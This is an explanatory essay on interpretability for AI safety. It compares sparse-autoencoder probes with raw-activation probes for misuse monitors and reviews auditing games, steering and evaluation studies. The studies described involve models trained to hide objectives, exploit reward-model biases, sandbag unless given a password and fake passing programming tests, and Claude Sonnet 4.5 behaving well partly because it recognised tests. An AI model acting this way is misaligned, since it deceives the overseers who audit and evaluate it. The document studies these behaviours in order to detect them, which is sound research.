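Developers begin with labelled examples. For a cyberattack monitor, these are harmful requests and harmless ones, including harmless ones that look suspicious, such as an administrator's question about defending a network. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the procedure for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. They run the model on every example and record the activation of each token at a layer near the middle. The simplest probe multiplies each activation $x_j$ by a list of weights $w$, averages the results over the $n$ tokens and adds an offset $b$:

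$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. The weights define a single direction in activation space, which the labels alone determine. That direction may match one of the model's features or blend hundreds of them, and the monitor works the same way in either case. Running the monitor adds very little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

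The developers then choose a threshold. A score above it sets off an alarm, and the system can refuse the request or pass it on for a closer check. Lowering the threshold raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that set off the alarm, while raising it increases the false negative rate, the share of harmful prompts that do not. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two rates on a separate set of examples, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

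False alarms matter because they can far outnumber correct detections when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million prompts are harmful, and a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 10%. It would catch 90 harmful prompts and flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

Research papers often report a different number, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient for comparing probes because it does not depend on a threshold, but it can hide failures that matter in deployment. If 0.1% of harmless prompts score higher than every harmful prompt, the AUC can still be 0.999, but any threshold with a false positive rate below 0.1% would miss every harmful prompt.

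### Do SAE latents make better probes?

An SAE probe adds a step by first passing the activation through the SAE's encoder, so the classifier works with the strengths of the latents. It was reasonable to expect this to help. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. It should then do better when examples are scarce or mislabelled, or when the monitor runs on new kinds of text.

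Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They mainly used the model Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token of each prompt. To build an SAE probe, they ranked the latents by how much their average strength differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression.

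In most of their comparisons, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method before seeing the test data, as someone using these methods in practice would have to. They tried every available method, picked the one with the best validation score and used it on the test set. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. With mislabelled training data, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

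For eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the test data, for example by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain logistic regression usually performed better than the SAE probe on the changed data.

In their preliminary findings, probes worked better when the SAE had more active latents per token and when the probe used more latents. Dictionary size made little difference on average, even though a different size gives a very different list of latents. This is what one would expect if classification doesn't depend on having the right list, although probes with similar average performance may still disagree on some prompts.

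An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes using each latent's maximum activation over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the comparison probe made poor use of the same information. In their tests, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. Taking the maximum over all tokens raised the figure to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% after they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

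In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied one safety task in more depth. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, and harmless prompts that contain harmful text, such as a request to count the words in that text. The hardest test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that did not occur in training.

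The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Around 20 latents together fit the training set and worked on test examples from the same sources, but did distinctly worse on the new data. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

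This is partly because the SAEs lose information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ instead of the activation $x$. This reduced performance by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the new data. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have seen almost no drop.

These results count against using SAE probes by default, but they are weaker evidence that SAEs have failed to find the model's concepts. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false even with a perfect and complete dictionary. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggests a failure to find the right concepts, either because the SAEs are poor or because "harmful intent" is not a single concept in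 the model. Both points have some force, since an SAE probe could hardly have beaten a plain probe with an AUC of 0.999, but it could have come closer.

SAEs did help the DeepMind team inspect their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before training, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a set of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also find this flaw without an SAE, by running a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where the probe scored highest.

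### What monitors in use are built on

The Gemini work by Kramár and colleagues is the strongest evidence from 2026 that a practical monitor doesn't need a dictionary. All the probes they describe work on raw activations, and the best performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

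Kramár and colleagues had the most difficulty with long prompts, a problem unrelated to the choice of basis. Suppose 40 harmful tokens score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 1.4 in a prompt of 100 tokens but −0.98 in one of 10,000, so a threshold of 0 misses the attack in the longer prompt. They therefore replaced the average with rules that depend on the highest-scoring part of the prompt. One of their best probes takes the highest weighted average over any 10 consecutive tokens.

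They also combined a probe with a language model, using the probe alone when its score is very low or very high and the language model for the cases in between. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars are wide. None of these techniques greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

These probes are not unique either. Training from different random starting weights gave noticeably different results, especially for nonlinear probes, so Kramár and colleagues trained many and kept those that did best on validation data. Because monitors can be compared by their error rates, variation between runs makes it possible to pick a better one.

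*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports similar experiments with a linear probe on activations from all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The probe uses no feature dictionary. The researchers set the threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. Combining the probe with a separate classifier model made the defence more robust and reduced the compute it needed. The probe and the classifier tended to share fewer mistakes than two classifier models did. The paper suggests such probes as a possible first stage of a defence.

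Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a deployed monitor that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Goodfire, an interpretability company, built it with the Japanese internet company Rakuten to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The developers could not train on real customers' data for privacy reasons, so they trained on artificial messages and needed a probe that would still work on real ones. Their SAE probe found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations did, including probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

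Goodfire suggests several possible reasons why its results differ from those of earlier studies. The shift from artificial to real data may have been larger, the task was to label individual tokens, and much of the text was Japanese. In English-only tests, the SAE probe had no advantage. The SAE was also smaller, with eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, while earlier work mostly used 32 times as many. Goodfire tested some of these explanations by comparing languages and by varying the shift to new data, the amount of training data and the share of wrong labels, but it leaves a fuller explanation to later research. Goodfire is also a company that sells this kind of work. A small text classifier trained for the task matched the SAE probe on one measure and beat it on another, so accuracy alone did not require a dictionary.

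The Rakuten monitor reads the activations of a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the agent and processes the same messages. The monitor's latents therefore only have to carry information about the text, and don't need to match any feature of the agent's own model.

Some developers accept lower accuracy so that people can inspect the alarms. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, propose a monitor that predicts whether an AI agent needs to call an external tool and how risky the call would be. They report that a probe on raw activations predicts better, but they keep the SAE so that an auditor can see which latents contributed to a warning. They also switch off the most important latents to see whether the warning changes. They note that this tests what the monitor relies on, not what causes the agent to act.

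| Monitor | What the probe reads | Dictionary? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack requests (Kramár and colleagues) | Raw activations of Gemini | No | Informed deployed probes |
| Jailbreaks (*Constitutional Classifiers++*) | Raw activations of Claude Sonnet 4 | No | Tested |
| Personal data (Goodfire) | SAE latents of a separate Llama model | Yes | Deployed |
| Tool use by agents (Tatsat and Shater) | SAE latents of the agent's model | Yes | Proposed |

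### Where a single latent fails

The simplest way to monitor for a concept with a dictionary is to find a latent with a suitable label and raise an alert whenever it is active. This is also the riskiest way, because the latent may stay inactive in some cases that its label suggests it covers.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase at all, and a developer could not have predicted this from the English results.

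Labels can also be wrong. One latent identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for Italy would have missed it.

Absorption causes a more systematic failure, in which a general latent stays inactive on cases where a more specific one activates instead. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a latent for mathematics that is inactive on algebra. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this would affect a monitor.

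Let $g$ and $a$ be orthogonal unit vectors for mathematics and algebra. A geometry text has the activation $g$, and an algebra text has the activation $g + a$. A dictionary with the directions $g$ and $a$ needs two active latents for an algebra text, while a dictionary with $g$ and the combined direction $(g+a)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only the combined latent, at strength $\sqrt{2}$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, but sparsity favours the second, in which the mathematics latent is zero on every algebra text.

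Suppose that 200 of 1,000 mathematical texts are about algebra. A monitor that uses only the mathematics latent misses all 200, a false negative rate of 20%. If the developer's test set contains no algebra, the measured rate is zero. A linear probe with weights $w = g$ gives all 1,000 texts a score of 1. A probe on the second dictionary can do the same, because the dictionary still contains the information that the single-latent monitor does not use. The probe needs a weight of 1 on the mathematics latent and $1/\sqrt{2}$ on the combined one, since $\sqrt{2} \times 1/\sqrt{2} = 1$.

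Tian and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, whatever their cause. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on new texts similar to those that activate it. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate it, asked for 10 more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. They used example texts instead of a written description of the latent so that a bad description could not make a sensitive latent look insensitive.

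They sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million latents in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, and could test 2,061 of them. Most did well, but of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. A clear and accurate label is therefore a poor guide to how many cases a latent will miss.

To test whether the new texts were bad imitations, human judges compared texts with the original examples without knowing where they came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had activated it.

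Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. On average, a latent in the largest dictionaries missed about 14% of the new texts, roughly twice as many as in the smaller ones. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in all seven SAE designs they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. These averages cover only fairly common latents that respond to short passages, which leaves out 79% of latents in the largest SAEs. The figures may therefore not hold for the rare concepts that a safety monitor often targets.

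One advantage of single latents is that they have no weights to fit to bad labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences and used it on a standard grammar dataset with many labelling errors. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was right more often than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

### What changes when the dictionary is retrained

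Non-uniqueness mainly creates extra work for a monitor's developers. A latent's index in one dictionary doesn't identify the same latent in another, and a retrained dictionary may not contain a close match. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of latents recurred across training runs on Llama, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that about three quarters did on GPT-2. At those rates, between 5 and 12 of the latents in a 16-latent probe would have a counterpart after retraining.

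The developers would then have to choose latents again, fit new weights and set a new threshold. This is mostly automatic, and they can reuse their labelled examples. Labelling the new latents takes more care, since automatic labels can be wrong. Testing is the riskiest step to skip, because the new latents may fail where the old ones worked. A monitor that handled French before retraining might not afterwards, even if its average accuracy is unchanged.

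Retraining an SAE dictionary doesn't affect a probe on raw activations, but both this kind of probe and an SAE probe need new tests when the model changes. Developers who want an SAE probe can keep the dictionary fixed, as Goodfire did while training its probes, and add new probes without altering the old ones.

Retraining the dictionary matters more when people rely on the reasons attached to an alarm. Two dictionaries may support equally accurate monitors that flag the same action but list different latents as the cause. An auditor who compares alarms from before and after retraining could mistake a change in the dictionary for a change in the agent's behaviour.

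## Does auditing a model for hidden objectives need a canonical basis?

Discovering a hidden objective does not require a canonical basis. The auditor doesn't know in advance what the objective is, and so has no labelled examples to train a probe on. But the auditor can use a feature dictionary to get ideas about what to look for, then check them against the model's behaviour or its training data. The quality of the dictionary matters more when an audit finds nothing, because the evidence may be in something the dictionary leaves out.

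### The blind auditing game

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find out what it was.

The objective concerned a common method of training chatbots, in which a second model, called a reward model, scores the chatbot's answers. Developers train the reward model to imitate human judgement, and train the chatbot to get high scores. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, a chatbot that knows about them can exploit them instead of giving good answers.

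The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, which they called biases. According to one of them, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even if the recipe is for an omelette. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in three ways:

- They trained it on artificial documents, such as made-up blog posts and academic papers, that described all 52 biases as real.
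- They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and kept the other five for testing.
- They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The model went on to exploit biases it had not been trained to exploit. The only link between chocolate in an omelette and the other behaviours is the belief that reward models give them all high scores. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

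The four teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. Only three of them could search a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the researchers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours. They asked each team to identify the behaviour's root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

Auditors who talked to the model found many oddities, including chocolate in a sushi recipe. When they asked it to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors wrote the start of the model's answer as a private note about what to leave out, and the model sometimes completed the note by mentioning reward models.

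These clues helped, but the decisive step was finding the few training documents that described the biases. A team could then read the list or prompt the model for everything it had learned about the subject. All three teams with access to the training data gave a correct answer, and the team without it failed. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams, and notes that a real model's training data may not explain its problems so conveniently.

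### How SAE latents led to the documents

The fastest team found the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The route went through a sparse autoencoder:

1. The researcher gave the model a prompt which stated that the assistant was an AI with potentially concerning behaviours.
2. The SAE showed which latents were active on this prompt.
3. The researcher looked through these latents by reading the training texts on which each was most active.
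4. One latent was most active on passages about the biases of reward models.
5. Those passages came from the artificial documents, which explained the behaviour.

The prompt and the documents both discuss AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so the researchers also tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. With the same prompt as the query, it found the documents equally well. The SAE was therefore sufficient but not necessary for this discovery, although the method had at first seemed to be a way to extract knowledge that the model was hiding.

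The SAE had an advantage in a harder search. Suppose an auditor has only the omelette recipe and wants to know why it contains chocolate. Semantic search with the recipe as the query returns other recipes. The latents active while the model writes the recipe include some for cooking and some for reward-model biases. The researchers switched the bias latents on and off and showed that these latents were partly responsible for the chocolate. Searching the documents cannot provide this kind of evidence, because it doesn't change anything inside the model. However, the researchers ran this experiment in a follow-up study, when they already knew the answer.

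The model may also have been unusually easy to audit because it was trained on documents that state its biases outright. In a forum discussion of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, one of the researchers agreed that this training was plausibly quite important to the success of all the techniques. When the model generated text from an empty prompt, 2.4% of the samples revealed information about the biases. The researcher expected a rate near zero if the documents had been part of the model's original training data. A model might also acquire an objective through reinforcement learning without training on any documents that describe it.

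### Why one adequate dictionary is enough for a discovery

An auditor who reports a specific hidden objective claims that the model has at least one. One good example is enough to establish that claim, no matter how the auditor found it.

Suppose that dictionary A has a latent for reward-model biases and dictionary B does not. An auditor using A suspects that the model exploits these biases, and tests this by asking it for omelette, sushi and salad dressing recipes and counting how often chocolate appears. An auditor using B might never think of this test, but would get the same result by running it. The count measures the model's behaviour and does not involve the dictionary, so by the earlier criterion this measurement does not need a canonical basis.

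The three properties of a canonical basis therefore matter much less here than one might expect. The dictionary need not be unique, since a lead from any dictionary will do. Its latents need not be atomic, because a latent that combined reward models with cooking would still have pointed the auditor towards the objective. The dictionary only has to be complete enough for one latent to do this, and an objective that appears in 52 different behaviours gives the auditor many chances to find such a latent.

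Differences between dictionaries can even help the auditor. If each dictionary independently had a 50% chance of containing a useful latent, two dictionaries would give the auditor a 75% chance of at least one lead, and three would give 87.5%. The real gain would be smaller, because SAEs with similar training miss many of the same features. But Paulo and Belrose found interpretable latents in one dictionary that were absent from another, so a second SAE could supply leads that the first did not.

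This is also why the poor results of SAE probes in monitoring don't settle whether SAEs are useful in audits. A monitor's developers have labelled examples of what they want to detect, but auditors can't write down examples of an objective they haven't thought of. They can use an SAE to find concepts without specifying what to look for, then decide which ones deserve attention. Once a latent has led them to a concept, they can collect examples and switch to a probe or a behavioural test. On this view, SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

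The argument depends on confirming the lead in some other way, which can be difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to conceal what they could do by performing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Training these models on a single correct demonstration of the task restored their full performance. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been concealing its abilities.

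When the behavioural evidence is unclear, as it is here, an auditor has to rely more on the latent itself. It then matters whether the latent is labelled correctly, whether it influences the behaviour, and whether a second dictionary would lead to a different interpretation. Auditors have the strongest case for ignoring non-uniqueness when the behaviour is easy to recognise once they know to look for it.

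### A similar audit with a different dictionary

Nobody seems to have published an audit that repeats the search on the same model with only the SAE's seed or size changed, so there is no direct measurement of how often another dictionary would have led to the same discovery.

The closest experiment is by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They taught the 52 biases to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it to exploit them and hide that it was doing so. Both the model and the SAE differ from those in the original game. The original SAE's training data included the artificial documents, while the replication used a ready-made SAE from Goodfire, trained only on ordinary chats with the unmodified Llama.

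Sheshadri and colleagues measured how active each latent was at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They summed these values over all the prompts in one of their training sets and inspected the top 20 latents. One was active when the model exploited a bias in conversation by putting a country's population in brackets, writing needless decimal places, recommending films or encouraging the user to vote. It was also active in the artificial documents, on passages that described the biases.

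In the original Llama, the same latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms and discussions of machine learning. It is clearly not atomic, yet it tracked the hidden objective across very different topics. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that did not. A label such as "technical content" would have raised little suspicion. To notice the connection, an auditor would have to read the texts that activate the latent in the altered model instead of relying on a label from the original one.

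The latent was informative where two methods based only on the model's output had stopped working. One makes the model write the user's next message, and the other makes it continue a third-person description of the assistant. In the original game's model, these methods revealed the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. In the replication, both rates were close to zero after concealment training.

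Ready-made dictionaries can also have deliberate gaps. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the latents from its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. Some were never active, and others concerned harmful content, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. These removals would hardly affect a search for reward-model biases, but they alone could cause an auditor to miss an objective related to violence.

### How much an SAE improves the success rate

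People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can restart an AI agent as often as they like, so they can measure how much a tool helps. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent investigate the model from the original game using chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and often got stuck on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Bricken and colleagues describe interpretability and semantic search as key to winning. They developed the agent on this game, so its success rate on others could be lower.

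*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested more tools on a much wider range of models. The researchers implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They implanted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. These four combinations for each behaviour produced 56 models.

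The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool and ended each investigation with ten guesses. A language model that was given the answer counted the investigation as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. With each of the three best tools, it succeeded in between 51.6% and 58.0%. None of these tools uses the model's activations. In each, another language model writes many varied prompts, and the agent sees all the responses. The best one makes the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format.

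The SAE tool showed the agent which latents were most active on 50 standard prompts, after a language model had filtered out those that concerned only syntax or seemed to be noise. It brought little benefit for any of the four kinds of training. But it did make a large difference for one model, which had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The latents included some for AI governance and for criticism of government, and these led the agent to ask about specific laws. Other tools helped even more:

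| Tool, in addition to chat | Uses a dictionary? | Successes in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | 8 |
| Activation oracle | No | 14 |
| Many varied prompts, with the start of each answer supplied | No | 15 |
| Many varied prompts in plain text | No | 15 |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Comparing it with the SAE isn't quite fair, because the two read different layers. The audited model was also one of twelve the researchers used while developing their tools, so the figures for the additional tools may be somewhat inflated.

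A better dictionary would not have prevented every failure. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The SAE tool returned a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and failed to guess the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces relevant evidence but doesn't help the agent reach the right conclusion. They expect the gap may narrow with agents more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when it was released.

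How the developers had trained the hidden behaviour mattered more than whether the auditor had an SAE. The five tools that use activations, including the SAE, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points, possibly because an unhelpful tool takes up time the agent could have spent on ordinary questions.

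### Turning activations into text without a dictionary

Activation oracles are the clearest evidence that even an audit of a model's internals can work without a feature dictionary. In *AuditBench*, the oracle received the activation at each token of a prompt and described it in ordinary language. The researchers asked it the same question five times per token because its answers varied. Across all 14 behaviours, oracles were one of the two strongest tools that use activations, and they improved on chat alone for 8 of them.

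The survey by Barez and colleagues covers several related methods. LatentQA also trains a language model to put activations into words, while Patchscopes use the audited model itself to explain its intermediate representations. An older technique, the logit lens, needs no additional training. It multiplies the activation $h$ from a middle layer by the matrix $W_U$ that the model normally uses at the end to score every possible next token:

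$$\text{scores} = W_U h$$

The logit lens shows roughly which tokens the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. It gave the agents in *AuditBench* little help.

These methods avoid the question of which dictionary is right, but they do not remove ambiguity. An oracle can give five different descriptions of one activation, and a fluent description may be false. In discovery, a false description wastes the time spent checking it, just as a misleading latent does, and that can be a lot of time. Another tool in *AuditBench* steered the model towards honesty, but steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. The agents followed up these false confessions, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

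Developers already audit models before release, but the published accounts make it hard to tell how much dictionaries contribute. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals and other problems in 2025, and Bricken and colleagues say that their agents assisted with audits of the Claude 4 models. One agent had interpretability tools, and a second held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. Both found notable behaviours, but the findings that Bricken and colleagues point to in the published assessment came from the second agent. Anthropic also steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 during testing. A developer would have to run such an audit with and without an SAE to find out what the SAE adds, as *AuditBench* does for models with implanted behaviours.

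### When many latents share one description

An auditor can't read the example texts for every latent in a large dictionary, so usually starts with short labels. Several latents often have the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents.

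To measure how much a label leaves open, McCann calculates the remaining uncertainty about which latent it refers to. If $n_a$ latents have the label $a$ and there are $N$ latents in total, this is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

A label that belongs to a single latent adds nothing to the sum, since $\log_2 1 = 0$. For the whole collection, $H$ is 2.85 bits, so a person who knows only the label is about as uncertain as if they were choosing among $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ equally likely latents.

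The figures probably overstate the problem for a typical audit. They combine two models and many layers, while an auditor often works with one SAE at one layer. Many of the labelled latents also concern the grammar of nouns and verbs. But labels also collide within a single layer and component, where ten latents had the label "she" and nine had the label "he". McCann did not study labels written by language models, but expects them to collide at least as often.

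The usual way of scoring labels does not reveal the problem. A language model acts as a judge, reading the label and predicting which texts will activate the latent. "Plural nouns" can score well for each of 101 latents without distinguishing any of them from the rest. McCann proposes a test that compares a latent with its closest neighbours. The judge reads one text that activates only that latent and another that activates only a neighbour, then picks the text that fits the label better. A label that describes both latents equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as the usual one.

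Collisions do little harm when an auditor only needs an idea of what to ask the model. If seven latents have the label "AI regulation", any of them would prompt the auditor to ask about regulation. Collisions cause problems when people use a label to identify a particular latent. If one auditor reports that "the deception latent" was active, another may look up a different one. A more useful report would give the dictionary, the latent's number and some of the texts that activate it. Collisions can also hide evidence, because an auditor can't tell an unusual latent with a bland label from dozens of harmless ones by label alone.

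A canonical basis would not solve this, because even atomic, perfectly identified features can share a description, as McCann points out. The labels in the collection average about three words, which is too short to tell thousands of similar features apart.

### What an audit that finds nothing can show

A failed search supports a much weaker conclusion than a successful one. It shows only that this auditor, with these tools and this amount of time, did not find a hidden objective. That result is more reassuring if the auditor would probably have found one had it existed.

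Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden objective, and let $s$ be the probability that the audit would find it if it exists. Assume for simplicity that the auditor never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden objective is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

The numerator is the chance that a hidden objective exists and the audit missed it, and $1-p$ is the chance that no hidden objective exists.

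*AuditBench* suggests how much $s$ can vary. Its best tool succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models that learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models that learned from conversations and received the stronger training, the average across tools was 22.2%. Starting from $p = 10\%$, a failed audit lowers the probability to 1.5% in the first case and only to 8.0% in the second. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which success rate is closer to their own. Both rates may also be too high for a real audit, because the agents had ten guesses and a judge who knew the answer picked out the correct one.

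Repeating the audit helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Four independent attempts, each with the 13% success rate of Bricken and colleagues' agents, would find the objective at least once in $1 - 0.87^4 \approx 43\%$ of cases. Bricken and colleagues had to pool the findings of many agents to reach 42%. Agents with the same tools may repeatedly miss the same things, and someone still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

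False alarms are also a problem. In the final sandbagging game, auditors had to judge five models, two of which were concealing their abilities. After 160 hours of work without training the models, the auditors had classified only one correctly, missing one of the two and wrongly accusing all three models that were concealing nothing. Probes for deception correctly raised suspicion about one model but also reacted to harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the opposing team had trained into the models as decoys. After another 80 hours, with training allowed, the auditors had classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. They found SAEs somewhat promising but found no strong evidence that they would have changed the result.

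Completeness therefore matters for failed audits in a way it does not for successful ones. Missing concepts lower $s$, as do misleading labels and latents that fail to activate when they should. A unique dictionary can still be incomplete, so uniqueness would not solve this problem. Even with a complete dictionary, $s$ would stay below 1 as long as auditors can overlook evidence, as the agents did with the programming latent. The claim that a model contains no harmful features is stronger still, because it covers everything the model represents, not only what the auditor searched for.

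A developer can estimate $s$ with auditing games. The developer implants known objectives in copies of a model, has auditors search for them without knowing what they are, and reports the success rate alongside the result for the real model. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar test with the agent that holds many conversations, which found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. Such estimates may be too optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model to have one specific behaviour changes a small, easily interpreted part of its representations, while an objective that develops gradually may be spread more widely and harder to find.

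## Do steering, removing and explaining behaviour need a canonical basis?

Steering does not need a canonical basis, because any direction that changes the behaviour as intended is enough. Removing a piece of knowledge is more demanding, because the edit has to affect every part of the model that encodes it. Explaining a behaviour is the most demanding when a safety decision depends on ruling out other explanations. But rival explanations matter only if they would lead to different decisions, so most safety claims do not require a full canonical basis.

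### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct while nobody was logging its actions. It took no misaligned actions, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took them in about 11% of the scenarios. But in more than 80% of them, the new model also wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended partly on recognising tests, and it might behave worse in real use.

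Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers investigated this by steering. They collected 14 directions that might represent the recognition of a test. Ten were directions of SAE latents, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts and needed no dictionary. For these, the researchers calculated

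$$v = h(x^+) - h(x^-)$$

where $h$ is the activation on the last token of a prompt. In one pair, $x^+$ was "The following is a fictional scenario." and $x^-$ was "The following is a real scenario." They then subtracted a multiple of one direction from the activation at every token and repeated the tests:

| Test | Answers that mention a test, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions after steering |
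|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE latents, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and caused no misaligned actions, so random disturbance alone does not explain the result. Anthropic could not rule out that some of the 14 directions also carried something about ethical behaviour, or that steering had damaged the model's reasoning. It concluded only that the good behaviour was "partially conditioned" on recognising tests. Even when steered with the most effective direction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than Claude Sonnet 4.

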